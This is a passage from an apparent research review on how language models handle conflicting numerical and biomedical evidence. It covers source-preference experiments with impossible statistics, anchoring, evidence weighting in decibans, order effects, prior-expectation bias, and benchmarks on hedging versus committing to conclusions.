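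The judge and the experts gave almost the same average for cross-method comparison, 0.74 and 0.76, but the three experts disagreed about what a good reconciliation looks like. Komarla and Szymanski suggest that a team can leave the grading to the judge where it tracks human scores closely. Their other test, which sends dimensions with a wide spread between graders back to human experts, is better here because the averages don't reflect the experts' disagreement.

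The paper's text describes one OpenAI judge for all 11 candidates, but its results table lists Opus as the judge of the OpenAI models. If the text is right, the judge graded models from its own family. If the table is right, different judges graded the two companies' models, and a harsher judge could account for some of the gap between Opus at 0.92 and the best OpenAI score of 0.82. The researchers also note that the model, the prompt and the background material all changed between the two studies, so the improvement in the overall score can't be attributed to the stronger model alone.

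## How models weigh conflicting numbers

Few of Komarla's reports seem to have involved a real disagreement. Other studies from 2026 did give models conflicting numbers, but these came from different people or experiments, not from several methods applied to one dataset. That changes what makes a good answer, because a reader can reasonably average estimates from separate sources, or give more weight to a view that several of them share, but agreement among three calculations on the same table doesn't show that a fourth is wrong.

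A model given an adjusted and an unadjusted odds ratio must decide how much each number should count, much like the models in these studies. It has a few figures, a sentence or two about where each came from, and a request for one answer. If technical wording, the order of the results or an expected conclusion sways a model when the figures come from four people, it could also do so when they come from different analyses of the same data, though perhaps by a different amount.

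### One dissenter among four sources

In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave models a made-up workplace chat in which four sources estimate the same quantity, then asked for a single best estimate. In one scenario, investors want to know what share of customers a company keeps. A senior partner, a bank, a contact at another firm and an in-house analyst each give a figure. The other two scenarios concern the return on an advertising campaign and the prevalence of a disease.

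The analyst's message came in six versions. In the customer retention scenario they were:

| Version | What the analyst says about an estimate of 75% |
|---|---|
| Bare claim | It came from a model of customer losses |
| Sound method | It came from 18 months of records on 2,400 accounts, with a correction for testing several customer groups |
| Sound method, valid statistics | The same, with a 95% confidence interval from 72% to 78% |
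| Sound method, impossible statistics | The same, with an interval from 74.97% to 75.03% and a p-value of 0.0000001 |
| Unsuitable method | Technical terms from a kind of analysis that does not fit the question |
| Unsuitable method with statistics | The same terms, with a measure of how well the model fits |

With 2,400 accounts, the interval should extend about 1.7 percentage points on each side of the estimate. An interval of 0.03 points on each side would require about 8 million accounts. The flaws in the other two scenarios are harder to see. The advertising analyst splits 14 regions into two groups of seven and reports a p-value of 0.00003. There are 3,432 ways to make that split, so the test can't give a p-value below 1/3,432, or about 0.0003. The disease analyst reports a correlation of 0.97 between two measurements so noisy that their correlation could not exceed about 0.75.

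To measure how far the analyst moved a model, Pradhan and Goley used a Source Preference Index:

SPI = (model's estimate − consensus) / (dissenting value − consensus)

The consensus is the average of the other sources. An index of 0 means that the model stayed with the consensus, and 1 means that it adopted the dissenter's figure. In one trial the other sources gave 85%, 82% and 80%, for a consensus of about 82%, while the analyst gave 49% with an interval from 48.97% to 49.03%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the interval was suspicious and "seems unrealistically precise". It then settled on an estimate of 52% to 55%:

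(52 − 82) / (49 − 82) = 0.91

(55 − 82) / (49 − 82) = 0.82

The model had moved more than four-fifths of the way to a figure whose precision it had just called unrealistic.

A high index is not an error in itself, because the scenarios have no true answer and an analysis of 2,400 accounts arguably deserves more weight than a partner's hunch. The useful comparison is between two versions of the same message that give the same number and differ only in the reasons for believing it.

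### Valid and impossible statistics

Pradhan and Goley tested Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, and two open models, Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B. When the analyst was the only dissenter, a sound method with valid statistics raised the index by an average of 0.445 compared with a bare claim. An unsuitable method raised it very little. So the models respond to the content of a method's description, not only to how much jargon it contains.

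The models hardly responded to conflicts of interest, which moved the index by only 0.018. But the disclosures were indirect, such as a mention that the bank's analyst had priced the company's previous funding round, so the models may not have recognized them as warnings.

Adding impossible statistics to a sound method raised the index about 74% as much as adding valid ones did. Pradhan and Goley argue that impossible statistics should not raise it at all.

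That average hides a large difference between scenarios. The paper also reports the analyst's share of all four sources' influence on the estimate, where 25% would be an equal share:

| Model | Retention: method only | Retention: valid statistics | Retention: impossible statistics | Disease: method only | Disease: valid statistics | Disease: impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 60% | 72% | 60% | 74% | 75% | 84% |
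| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 66% | 44% | 76% | 84% | 88% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 62% | 46% | 61% | 69% | 76% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 35% | 48% | 43% | 51% | 62% | 68% |
| Qwen3 32B | 33% | 44% | 40% | 55% | 63% | 65% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 35% | 65% | 51% | 74% | 90% | 95% |

In the retention scenario, Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 gave almost no weight to the impossible interval, as the researchers say a rational reader should. Opus even rated the analyst lower because of it. When the researchers asked which source was most credible, without asking for an estimate, Opus chose the analyst 94% of the time when the analyst gave only a method, 98% when the statistics were valid and 52% when they were impossible.

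In the disease scenario, all six models gave the analyst more influence with an impossible correlation of 0.97 than with a valid one of 0.71, presumably because the higher number looks better. The advertising results were similar, but they are weaker evidence that the models failed to use knowledge they had, since most of them missed the flaw in that scenario even when they saw the claim alone.

### Noticing a flaw and using the number anyway

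To find out what the models could detect, Pradhan and Goley showed them each claim alone and told them to act as a statistical reviewer. All six models criticized every claim, including the valid ones, so the researchers counted only reviews that named the specific flaw. At least 95% of reviews did so for the retention interval. For the disease correlation, the rate was 75% to 97% for five of the models but 20% for GPT-5.4. For the advertising p-value, it ranged from 0% to 23%.

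In the group chats, the models rarely raised the same objections. An LLM judge read the written reasoning of every model except GPT-5.4, whose reasoning OpenAI does not release. The models questioned the impossible interval in 12% to 29% of retention trials, and the other two flaws in about 1% to 6%. After questioning a statistic, they often still endorsed the analyst. The three Claude models did so in 48% to 77% of these cases in the retention scenario and 84% to 96% in the other two. In one disease trial, Opus wrote that the correlation of 0.97 might reflect overfitting (a model fitting noise in its data), then cited the same correlation as a strength.

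These rates are rough. The judge and a human reader agreed only moderately on what counted as questioning. One of the paper's advertising examples also includes a confidence interval that is not in the published materials, so some examples may come from an earlier version of the experiment.

The comparison between reviewing and estimating also changes two things at once. The reviewer sees one claim and has orders to look for problems, while the model in the chat sees four claims and has to produce a number. Pradhan and Goley partly separated the two by adding warnings to the chat. An instruction to think critically did almost nothing. An instruction to check each source's statistics for consistency reduced trust in impossible figures in all six models, but it reduced trust in valid figures too. The third warning was a checklist of the relevant checks, such as whether an interval is too narrow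 for the sample size. It changed the index as follows:

| Model | Impossible statistics: no warning | Impossible statistics: checklist | Valid statistics: no warning | Valid statistics: checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
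| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.81 |

Pradhan and Goley call the checklist's effect "blanket skepticism", which seems too harsh. The checklist widened the gap between valid and impossible statistics in every model, and GPT-5.4's trust in the valid ones hardly fell. However, Sonnet's index for valid statistics fell by 0.30, and trust in the impossible figures rose in two of the models. The checklist also listed the kinds of flaw in advance, which someone asking a model for help usually can't do.

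### What the models encode

Pradhan and Goley also used probes to look inside the two open models. Each layer of a language model turns text into a long list of numbers. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts from those numbers what kind of text the model was given. The researchers trained each probe on one scenario and tested it on another, so that it could not succeed just by recognizing particular words. They scored it on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

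A probe for telling sound methods from unsuitable ones scored 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo, while a probe for telling valid statistics from impossible ones scored 0.52 and 0.56. Both models therefore have a general signal for whether a method seems suitable, but apparently none for whether the reported figures are possible.

When the models were given only the analyst's claim, the probes for impossible statistics did much better, averaging 0.87 and 0.88. The researchers conclude that the chat suppresses the signal. That may be too strong, because the averages count a probe that is wrong every time as perfect, since reversing its answers would make it right. Probes trained on the disease scenario were wrong in this way when tested on the others. Even in the chat, a probe that only had to work within the retention scenario distinguished valid from impossible intervals almost perfectly in OLMo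 (0.995). The model had encoded some difference between the two intervals, perhaps only the extra decimal places, in a form specific to that scenario.

Training seems to strengthen the effect of sound methods much more than the effect of valid statistics. Between the first and last versions of OLMo that its developers published from different stages of training, the effect of a sound method over an unsuitable one grew from 0.44 to 0.61 on the index, while the effect of valid statistics over impossible ones grew only from 0.02 to 0.06. Pradhan and Goley suggest, but did not test, that this happens because published statistics are nearly always consistent, so a model learns to recognize credible methods without learning to check the numbers.

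When several methods are applied to one dataset, the more sophisticated analysis may be the wrong one, like the earlier adjustment for blood pressure after treatment. A model that responds mainly to how rigorous a method sounds would choose the adjusted analysis over the plain comparison. Impossible figures also turn up in real work, as in the worked example in Redo.io's prompt.

### Numbers that attract an estimate

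An estimate can also shift toward a number even when that number is not evidence for the answer, an effect psychologists call anchoring. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) tested six open models and found mostly positive anchoring effects, though their size varied widely between models. Earlier work summarized in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) suggests that models are more susceptible when they are unsure of an answer, even a correct one.

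Shifting an estimate toward a number is a mistake only if the number carries no information. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) describes a test that separates the two cases. The test gives a model a figure that is too high or too low by a factor of 1.5, presented as either relevant or irrelevant. It then subtracts the shift caused by the irrelevant figure from the shift caused by the relevant one.

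Anchoring does not explain Pradhan and Goley's results. In the trials that asked only which source was most credible, the models chose the analyst 76% to 100% of the time when the analyst cited impossible statistics, compared with 7% to 36% when the analyst made a bare claim.

Models are also influenced by who reports a number and how often it appears. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that when sources contradict each other, models favor those with a more credible reputation, and that the preferences models state when asked differ from those they act on. The researchers also trained models to stop giving a claim extra weight because it was repeated. Giving repeated claims extra weight would be especially harmful with several calculations on one dataset, because they often repeat a single finding.

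### Adding up evidence for and against

The Source Preference Index shows which way a model leans, but not how far it should lean. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard for how far a model should lean. Models read a biological hypothesis, such as a claim that a certain drug raises the activity of a certain gene in one type of cancer cell. They then saw up to 16 results from related experiments and stated how probable the hypothesis was after each one. The correct answer came from a real experiment that the models did not see.

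The researchers measured the effect of each result as a weight of evidence, in units called decibans:

weight of evidence = 10 × log₁₀(odds after the result ÷ odds before it)

Suppose a model starts with a probability of 50%, or odds of 1. One result alone would raise the probability to 80%, or odds of 4, so its weight is about +6 decibans. Another alone would lower the probability from 50% to 29%, or odds of 0.4, so its weight is about −4 decibans. If the results are independent pieces of evidence, their weights add up to about +2 decibans, which gives odds of 1.6 and a probability of 62%.

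To test this, Igoe and colleagues took a result that supported the hypothesis and made a copy with the effect reversed. They showed the models each version alone and then both together, in both orders. The gap between the weight of the pair and the sum of the two separate weights was:

| Model | Departure from adding the weights | What it would do to a probability of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.26 decibans | Move it to 51% or 52% |
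| Claude Opus 5 | 1.55 decibans | Move it to 59% |
| Qwen3 with reasoning | 2.87 decibans | Move it to 66% |
| Qwen3 without reasoning | 7.54 decibans | Move it to 85% |

By this measure, the best models combine opposing findings quite consistently. But GPT-5.6 Sol may be less consistent than its average departure of 0.26 decibans suggests. Changing a stated probability from 25% to 30% is already a shift of 1.1 decibans, so larger departures in opposite directions probably canceled out in the average.

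Some departures could also be reasonable. The reversed copy changed only the result, so the two versions reported opposite results for the same drug, gene and cells. A careful scientist might suspect an error and discount both.

This test does not apply to several methods run on one dataset, because their weights of evidence should not be added together. Once a model has the odds ratio and its confidence interval for a table, a chi-square test on the same counts adds close to 0 decibans of evidence.

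The models also tended to update too much. If a result shifts a model's odds by 10 decibans, the actual odds that the hypothesis is true should also shift by 10 decibans. For Qwen3 without reasoning, the actual odds shifted by only 1.3 decibans, so the model's updates were about eight times too large. The best of the models that the researchers trained on this task reached 8.9 decibans, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 fell in between. The method somewhat exaggerates overreaction in models that write out their probabilities, because it counts random variation in those probabilities as part of the update.

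GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 were fairly good at ranking likely hypotheses above unlikely ones, but the probabilities they stated tended to be too low and were no more accurate overall than a constant answer of 50%. Low probabilities were partly reasonable, because only about 9% of the measurements in the original drug data show a significant effect, whereas the researchers had arranged for half the hypotheses to be true. Telling the models to start from 50% helped only modestly.

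### The order of the evidence

Rearranging the same results should not change a conclusion. Igoe and colleagues placed one strong result first, fourth, seventh or last among ten, with uninformative results in the other places. Position had no clear effect on GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5 gave the result slightly less weight when it came first, by 0.27 decibans, which would move a probability of 50% by less than two percentage points. Qwen3 without reasoning gave it 0.69 decibans more when it came first. The largest effect, 1.01 decibans, was in a version of Qwen3 that the researchers had trained to output a probability without writing any text. That version also made the most accurate forecasts in the study, so a model can forecast accurately and still be affected by order.

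The order of evidence has larger effects in other tasks. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), models decided whether to convict a defendant as evidence arrived in rounds. When weak evidence followed strong evidence, the conviction rate fell sharply. Such deviations persisted even when the researchers told the models to update by Bayes' rule, under which order makes no difference. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) gave a model the same observations in different orders and found that it could end up with different beliefs, while a standard statistical method always reached the same final state.

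Training can stop the order of the evidence from affecting a model's answers, at least on a narrow task. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) did this by training models to imitate a program that makes recommendations using Bayes' rule.

The courtroom result is the most worrying for a lawyer or doctor. A report on one dataset often gives the main estimate first, then weaker secondary analyses. If each weak result lowers a model's confidence in the main finding, a thorough report could look less convincing than a short one, even when nothing in it contradicts that finding.

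### The pull of the expected answer

Earlier, GPT-4o and Gemini called a drink named HealthPlus beneficial regardless of what the data showed. In *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation*, Zeevi, Jensen and Strome (2026) studied how expectation influences stronger models, using a puzzle that has one best answer.

In the puzzle, several laboratories have repeated some of each other's experiments, but a copying accident may have reversed all of a laboratory's results, so that increases appear as decreases. If two laboratories report the same direction for a shared experiment, either both sets of records are reversed or neither is. If they report opposite directions, exactly one set is reversed. Suppose A agrees with B, and B agrees with C, but A disagrees with C. No combination of reversals explains all three comparisons, so the solver has to find one that explains as many as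 possible.

The real test had 12 laboratories and 24 constraints. The best answer satisfied 23 constraints, the second-best satisfied 22, and no other satisfied more than 21. When Zeevi and colleagues stated the constraints directly, GPT-5.6 Sol found the best answer in 43 of 48 cases and Claude Opus 5 found it in 46.

They then wrote the same constraints as 44 short laboratory reports, worded so that the second-best answer fit expected biology better than the best one. For comparison, they removed that advantage by reversing both laboratories' reports of some shared experiments. For example, two laboratories might report that a substance lowered the activity of a gene that most biologists would expect it to raise. Changing both reports to "raised" changes the biology, but the laboratories still agree, so the puzzle is the same.

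| How the model received the puzzle | GPT-5.6 Sol, best answer | Opus 5, best answer |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints stated directly | 90% | 96% |
| Reports, with biology favoring the second-best answer | 65% | 27% |
| Reports, with biology neutral | 77% | 79% |

Opus chose the second-best answer in 34 of 48 cases when biology counted against the best one, but only once when biology was neutral. The change for GPT-5.6 Sol was small enough to be due to chance. The smaller GPT-5.6 Terra also chose the second-best answer more often when biology favored it, in 34 cases compared with 14 when biology was neutral, so the results don't divide clearly by company.

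Following biology is a reasonable way to solve this puzzle, since reversed records are a good explanation when a laboratory's results repeatedly contradict well-known biology. The second-best answer agreed with expected biology in 15 to 21 more reports and broke only one more constraint. It was still wrong under the instructions, which allowed for a single inconsistent relation. Zeevi and colleagues do not claim that satisfying more constraints is always better science. However, a user cannot tell from the final answer whether it came from the reports or from the model's prior assumptions.

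When two analyses of the same dataset disagree, a language model could favor the one that matches what it learned in training. For example, a model trained on many texts about racial disparities in sentencing may favor the analysis that finds a disparity. Those texts are legitimate evidence about the world, but a lawyer who asks what a specific set of sentencing records shows needs the model to keep that evidence separate from the records.

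Zeevi and colleagues found that adding one sentence to the prompt could help. They asked the models to turn the reports into a formal problem before answering, and biology again favored the second-best answer. Opus found the best answer in 44% of cases, and in 92% when the researchers also mentioned that two laboratories had independently performed each experiment. They did not say which reports formed each pair. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well without the added sentence (88%) and with it (85%). For two analyses of one dataset, the equivalent would be to tell the model that both use the same patients and that only one adjusts for the size of the kidney stones.

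## Whether models commit to a conclusion or hedge

Two accounts of how models answer when results conflict seem opposed. Komarla writes that current models struggle to present conflicting signals without resolving them too early. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts*, found that models mostly fail to choose between opposing medical studies. Telling a model to keep every result in view makes sense if it settles on a conclusion too soon, but would worsen the problem if it already lists findings without ranking them.

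Komarla's claim is a remark in the paper's discussion and is not backed by a score. The model it describes was prompted for a single narrative and seldom had a real conflict to report. Zhang and colleagues have more evidence, since they measured eight models on 3,602 questions. But the conflicts they tested were between separate studies, so their results apply only indirectly to conflicts between methods used on one dataset.

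### The biomedical benchmark

Each question asks how two things are related, such as a drug and a gene, and comes with two to four abstracts from PubMed, an index of medical research. Zhang and colleagues took the pairs from a database of relationships between biomedical terms, choosing those with both positive and negative findings. An AI agent then sorted the questions by how the abstracts relate to each other:

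| Type | Example question | What the abstracts report | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compatible (1,440 questions) | How is interferon associated with leukopenia, a shortage of white blood cells? | Leukopenia is a side effect of interferon, and adding the compound matrine lowers the risk | Combine both findings |
| Apparent conflict (901) | How does oxidized LDL cholesterol affect the release of the protein cytochrome c in human aortic muscle cells? | Release rises in these cells, while a study of immune cells points the other way | Release rises in these cells |
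| Substantive conflict (780) | What is the relationship between the hormone ANP and the enzyme renin? | Some rat studies found that ANP stimulates renin, others that it inhibits renin | ANP inhibits renin, with the opposing findings as a limitation |
| Insufficient evidence (481) | How does sodium affect the hormone prolactin? | The abstracts cover only prolactin's effects on sodium | The abstracts do not establish this |

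In an apparent conflict, the studies' conditions explain the difference. In a substantive conflict, nothing in the abstracts does.

The researchers started with 5,000 questions and kept those that two expert reviewers and a language model all approved. About 96% of the compatible and insufficient-evidence questions passed review, compared with 60% of the apparent conflicts and 52% of the substantive conflicts. The agent's labels and proposed answers were evidently much less reliable where studies disagreed.

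The models then faced three tasks:

- **Recognition:** Name the type of evidence, given the question and the abstracts.
- **Behavior:** Write a short answer with a main conclusion, sources, a justification and limitations. An LLM judge checks whether the answer does what its type requires, takes a clear position, follows from the abstracts, covers the important evidence and stays consistent.
- **Agreement:** Reach the same main conclusion as a reference answer that the reviewers approved. The judge sees the reference this time, but only the main conclusion and limitations of the model's answer.

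For apparent conflicts, the recognition task used a broad question, and the other two tasks used a version that named the relevant condition, as in the table.

Most of the eight models were small or inexpensive. Several, including GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash, ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, so the scores may understate what they can do.

### Listing findings without choosing

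On average, the models recognized 80.5% of the compatible cases and 76.7% of those with insufficient evidence, but only about half of the substantive conflicts and about half of the apparent ones. They understated disagreements by classifying 34.9% of substantive conflicts as merely apparent and 29.7% of apparent conflicts as compatible findings.

The models' written answers were good except when the conflict was substantive. On the other three types of conflict, the strongest models usually scored 85% to 95% or higher. On substantive conflicts, agreement with the reference ranged from 4.10% to 33.85%, even when the researchers told the models the type of conflict.

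Zhang and colleagues had a language model diagnose the 5,376 answers that failed to match the reference in that setting. In 69.16% of them, the problem was that the answer preferred no conclusion. Only 1.49% misread the evidence. Converted to shares of all 780 substantive conflicts, the results for each model were:

| Model | Agreed with the reference | Chose another supported conclusion | Preferred no conclusion | Other failure |
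|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 4% | 4% | 86% | 6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 7% | 7% | 75% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 10% | 11% | 67% | 12% |
| MedGemma-27B | 11% | 7% | 72% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 8% | 69% | 10% |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 13% | 16% | 55% | 16% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 19% | 23% | 32% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 34% | 28% | 21% | 18% |

The stronger models committed more often, but frequently to a conclusion that differed from the reviewers' reference answer but had support from at least one abstract. Across all eight models, 862 answers agreed with the reference and 815 gave a different supported conclusion, so 51% of the supported conclusions matched the reference. Random guessing would have done about as well, because these questions typically set one direction of effect against its opposite. Either the models are poor at weighing studies, or the reference answers are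 not much better supported than the alternatives.

The judge, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, was also one of the eight models. Another of the eight, Gemini 3.6 Flash, regraded a sample of 400 answers and agreed with about 90% of the judge's decisions on the reference. Gemini was more lenient on substantive conflicts, passing 24% of answers compared with DeepSeek's 15%, but it found the same steep drop.

As a judge, DeepSeek was also inconsistent about what counts as commitment. Without the conflict type, it scored 12.9% of answers as agreeing with the reference, which requires taking one position. In the behavior task, it classified only 10.0% as taking one position. At least a fifth of the answers that matched the reference must therefore have passed one check for commitment and failed the other.

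### Why knowing the type of conflict helped so little

The models answered every question twice, once from the abstracts alone and once with the correct type and instructions for handling it. For a substantive conflict, the instructions were to choose one conclusion, justify it from the abstracts, and mention opposing evidence without canceling the choice. This changed the answers as follows:

| Substantive conflicts, all eight models | Abstracts alone | Type and instructions added |
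|---|---|---|
| Chose a conclusion and justified it | 6.3% | 17.1% |
| Took one position in the main conclusion | 10.0% | 20.4% |
| Supported its claims from the abstracts | 75.2% | 71.4% |
| Kept the same position throughout | 67.2% | 61.2% |
| Agreed with the reference | 12.9% | 13.8% |

A model that knows the type of conflict knows that it should choose a conclusion, but to decide which one, it has to compare the studies, for example by checking which study measured the outcome directly. A model that can't do this can still follow the instruction by picking a conclusion and either inventing a reason for it or retracting it under "limitations". The small declines in support and consistency suggest that some models did this.

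When the evidence was insufficient, the type practically gave away the answer, and the pass rate for behavior rose from 78.3% to 87.9%.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether their prompt had discouraged models from comparing study designs. They had told models not to use "quality rankings", which a model could take as a ban on preferring a randomized trial to a weaker study. On 100 substantive conflicts, they gave Qwen3.6-35B a clearer version that explicitly allowed such comparisons. Agreement rose from 6 answers to 9, an increase that could easily be due to chance. Having the model first extract each study's conditions and findings into a table didn't help either.

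The researchers conclude that guidance improves compliance but not scientific judgment. That is mostly fair, although the share of answers that passed both the behavior and agreement tasks rose from 2.9% to 6.8%. Overall agreement hardly changed, so the guidance probably helped models justify and present conclusions they would have reached anyway, which would still benefit users.

### Whether a model should have to choose

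Declining to choose may be the right response to a substantive conflict. By definition, the abstracts do not explain why the findings differ, so a careful scientist who had read only four abstracts might say that the evidence is split. Such an answer fails under the grading instructions "even if scientifically defensible".

An answer that differs from the reference can also be defensible. For a question about how a variant of the MTHFR gene relates to colorectal cancer, the reference answer is that the variant raises the risk. Gemini failed the question because it concluded that the variant lowers the risk, citing a meta-analysis and a review from the abstracts. Yet most researchers would give a meta-analysis more weight than a single study.

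How the reference answers were chosen may explain some of these cases. A formula first scored the candidate answers, starting original research at 0.65 and reviews at 0.62, with a bonus of up to 0.02 for the journal's citation ranking. The reviewers then confirmed that the category was correct, that the answer addressed the question, and that the abstracts supported it. Zhang and colleagues say they kept only conflicts in which one conclusion was clearly better supported, but an answer could meet all three criteria even if the opposite answer had equally good support.

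Zhang and colleagues argue for requiring a choice because medical research, unlike a collection of web pages, has recognized grounds for ranking evidence. A randomized trial normally outweighs a preliminary study, and a direct measurement outweighs a proxy. If a model lists every finding, its answer doesn't show whether it can apply such rules. An answer can still pass if it states its uncertainty, as long as it keeps to its conclusion. They acknowledge that other conclusions can have partial support in highly contentious cases.

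The policy works best for questions like the one where preliminary evidence conflicts with a randomized trial. Models often mentioned that comparison only among the limitations, although a doctor would want it to determine the answer. The policy is much harder to defend for the ANP question, where rat studies point in opposite directions. The 69.16% figure is therefore good evidence that these models often decline to choose, but it doesn't show how often they were wrong to decline.

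### When models commit too soon

Models can also be too definite about medical evidence. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) gave 24 models the studies behind reviews by Cochrane, a nonprofit that assesses medical evidence. The models had to say whether an outcome was higher, lower or no different with a treatment, or choose "uncertain effect" or "insufficient data". The best model matched the reviewers on 62% of the questions. The models did worst when the reviewers' answer was "uncertain effect", and in those cases they often chose a more definite answer.

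Forcing a model to choose does not produce good judgment. In *When Evidence Conflicts*, Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) gave six small open models two contradictory web documents on a health question and allowed them to answer only "yes" or "no". Reversing the order of the documents changed 11.4% to 25.2% of answers, depending on the model.

The answer format probably explains part of the contrast with Zhang and colleagues, whose models wrote free text and could list both sides. It can't explain all of it, because *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) found that models writing short reports from contradictory sources often took one side, even when told to hedge.

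Models may also commit more readily when they can read someone else's conclusion. Gumus (2026), in *EvidenceAgentBench*, tested four AI agents on medical questions that recent Cochrane reviews had answered. Of 639 answers by agents that had read the review, 114 stated the effect more strongly than the review's certainty rating allowed. A typical answer called the evidence low-certainty and then stated the effect as a plain fact. When Gumus hid the reviews, the agents more often erred toward caution. In a sample of 17 failed answers, 10 gave a lower certainty than the review and 2 overclaimed. The cautious agents had mostly given accurate reports of the evidence they could find.

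One possible explanation is that models repeat a ready-made conclusion too confidently but hesitate to draw their own from opposing studies. Komarla's model received finished results and instructions to turn them into one narrative, while Zhang and colleagues' models had to decide which studies to believe. No study has tested this explanation by giving the same models the same conflict in both forms.

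A single answer can both explain a conflict away too early and fail to give the reader a conclusion. A model does this when it writes that an effect "depends on the context" though nothing in the studies shows which context matters. In a report on sentencing, the equivalent would be "the disparity depends on the method used". The first fault is similar to the models' mistake of treating substantive conflicts as apparent ones.

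### A good answer for each cause of disagreement

How firmly a model should commit depends on why the results differ. For the four causes described earlier, the standard would be:

| Cause | A good answer | Resolving too early | Hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different scales | Explains that both numbers are correct and leads with the one that fits the question | Reports the more dramatic number alone | "The methods disagree about the size of the gap" |
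| Different tests near a threshold | Calls the evidence borderline and gives the estimate with its interval | "The difference is significant", from the one test below 0.05 | "The tests conflict" |
| Different adjustments | Chooses one and gives the causal reason | Prefers the adjusted figure because it sounds more rigorous | "The result depends on whether one adjusts" |
| Different theories of inference | States the assumption on which the answer turns | "There is a 95% probability of no effect" | "Bayesian and standard methods differ" |

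When two results differ only because they use different scales, the model has no reason to hedge about the disagreement. An odds ratio of 2.25 and a relative risk of 1.5 from the same table are both correct, and a model that treats them as competing findings adds unwarranted doubt. The estimates may still be uncertain for a separate reason, such as a small sample.

A model should describe a borderline result as borderline. Zhang and colleagues' rule would be wrong here, because p-values of 0.040 and 0.051 from the same counts give no reason to choose between "a difference" and "no difference". Gumus's grading scale uses a plain statement for high-certainty evidence, "probably" for moderate, "may" for low, and "very uncertain" for very low. The scale is for medical evidence as a whole, which involves more than a p-value, but a similar approach would work for a single table. With 60 cases per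 1,000 people in one group and 40 in the other, a model could write that the outcome may be more common in the first group.

Choosing an adjustment most resembles a substantive conflict, so a model should usually commit to one. In the kidney stone example, it should prefer the comparison within each stone size and explain why. If it lacks the background to choose, it should name the missing fact. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) makes a similar distinction for medical answers, using a five-point scale on which a generic hedge scores 2 and naming the source of the uncertainty scores 3. The top score requires separating what is established from what is unresolved and, where relevant, suggesting how to learn more. In the sentencing example, a model that reports the disparity with and without adjustment for prior convictions could also suggest looking for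 local data on stops and arrests, which might show whether biased policing contributed to those convictions.

When the methods rest on different theories of inference, the answer has to be conditional. In the births example, the model should state the prior, say which alternative to exact equality it finds more realistic, and explain why.

Models may seldom state the assumptions behind their answers unprompted. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested them on questions that lacked necessary context, such as who or what the question was about. Of 471 attempted answers, only 27 (5.7%) first stated an assumption or noted the missing context, and 52% were wrong. The questions did not concern statistical methods, but a request to say whether boys and girls are equally likely to be born similarly omits the prior.

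## When the model chooses the methods itself

Zhang and colleagues gave their models the opposing studies, but an agent that starts from raw data may report one conclusion and leave out the other analyses it ran or could have run. To see what such a report omits, researchers run many agents on the same data and compare the answers, an approach borrowed from studies of human analysts.

### Human analysts with one dataset

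In a 2018 study led by Raphael Silberzahn, 29 teams used the same data to test whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found statistically significant evidence of bias and nine did not. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* attributes such splits to reasonable decisions that add up, not to error or lack of expertise. The 0.05 significance threshold may also have exaggerated the split.

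Four years later, Nate Breznau and colleagues reported the results of 73 teams that used the same international survey to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies, such as pensions and unemployment benefits. The estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, randomly sampled 20 of these teams. About 22% of the sampled estimates were significantly negative, 19% were significantly positive, and the rest were compatible with no effect.

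The teams agreed more in their verdicts, the conclusions they drew from their estimates. Only 8 of 72 teams concluded that the data supported the hypothesis. But the share of each team's results that favored the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in verdicts, so teams with similar results could easily reach different conclusions.

### One prompt, run ten times

A single model can give different answers to the same request. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) gave six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google a task that a junior analyst might get. The models had to write code to combine 12 years of data on public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick, identify reappointments, and estimate how the reappointment rate varied with the number of appointments. The researchers ran each of 48 combinations of model, prompt style and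 temperature ten times. Temperature is a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely tokens.

The estimated slopes varied in sign and size, and runs with identical settings could differ even at a temperature of zero. Most runs still found no significant relationship, as a human analyst had. But a few runs where the model wrote the whole program at once did find a significant one.

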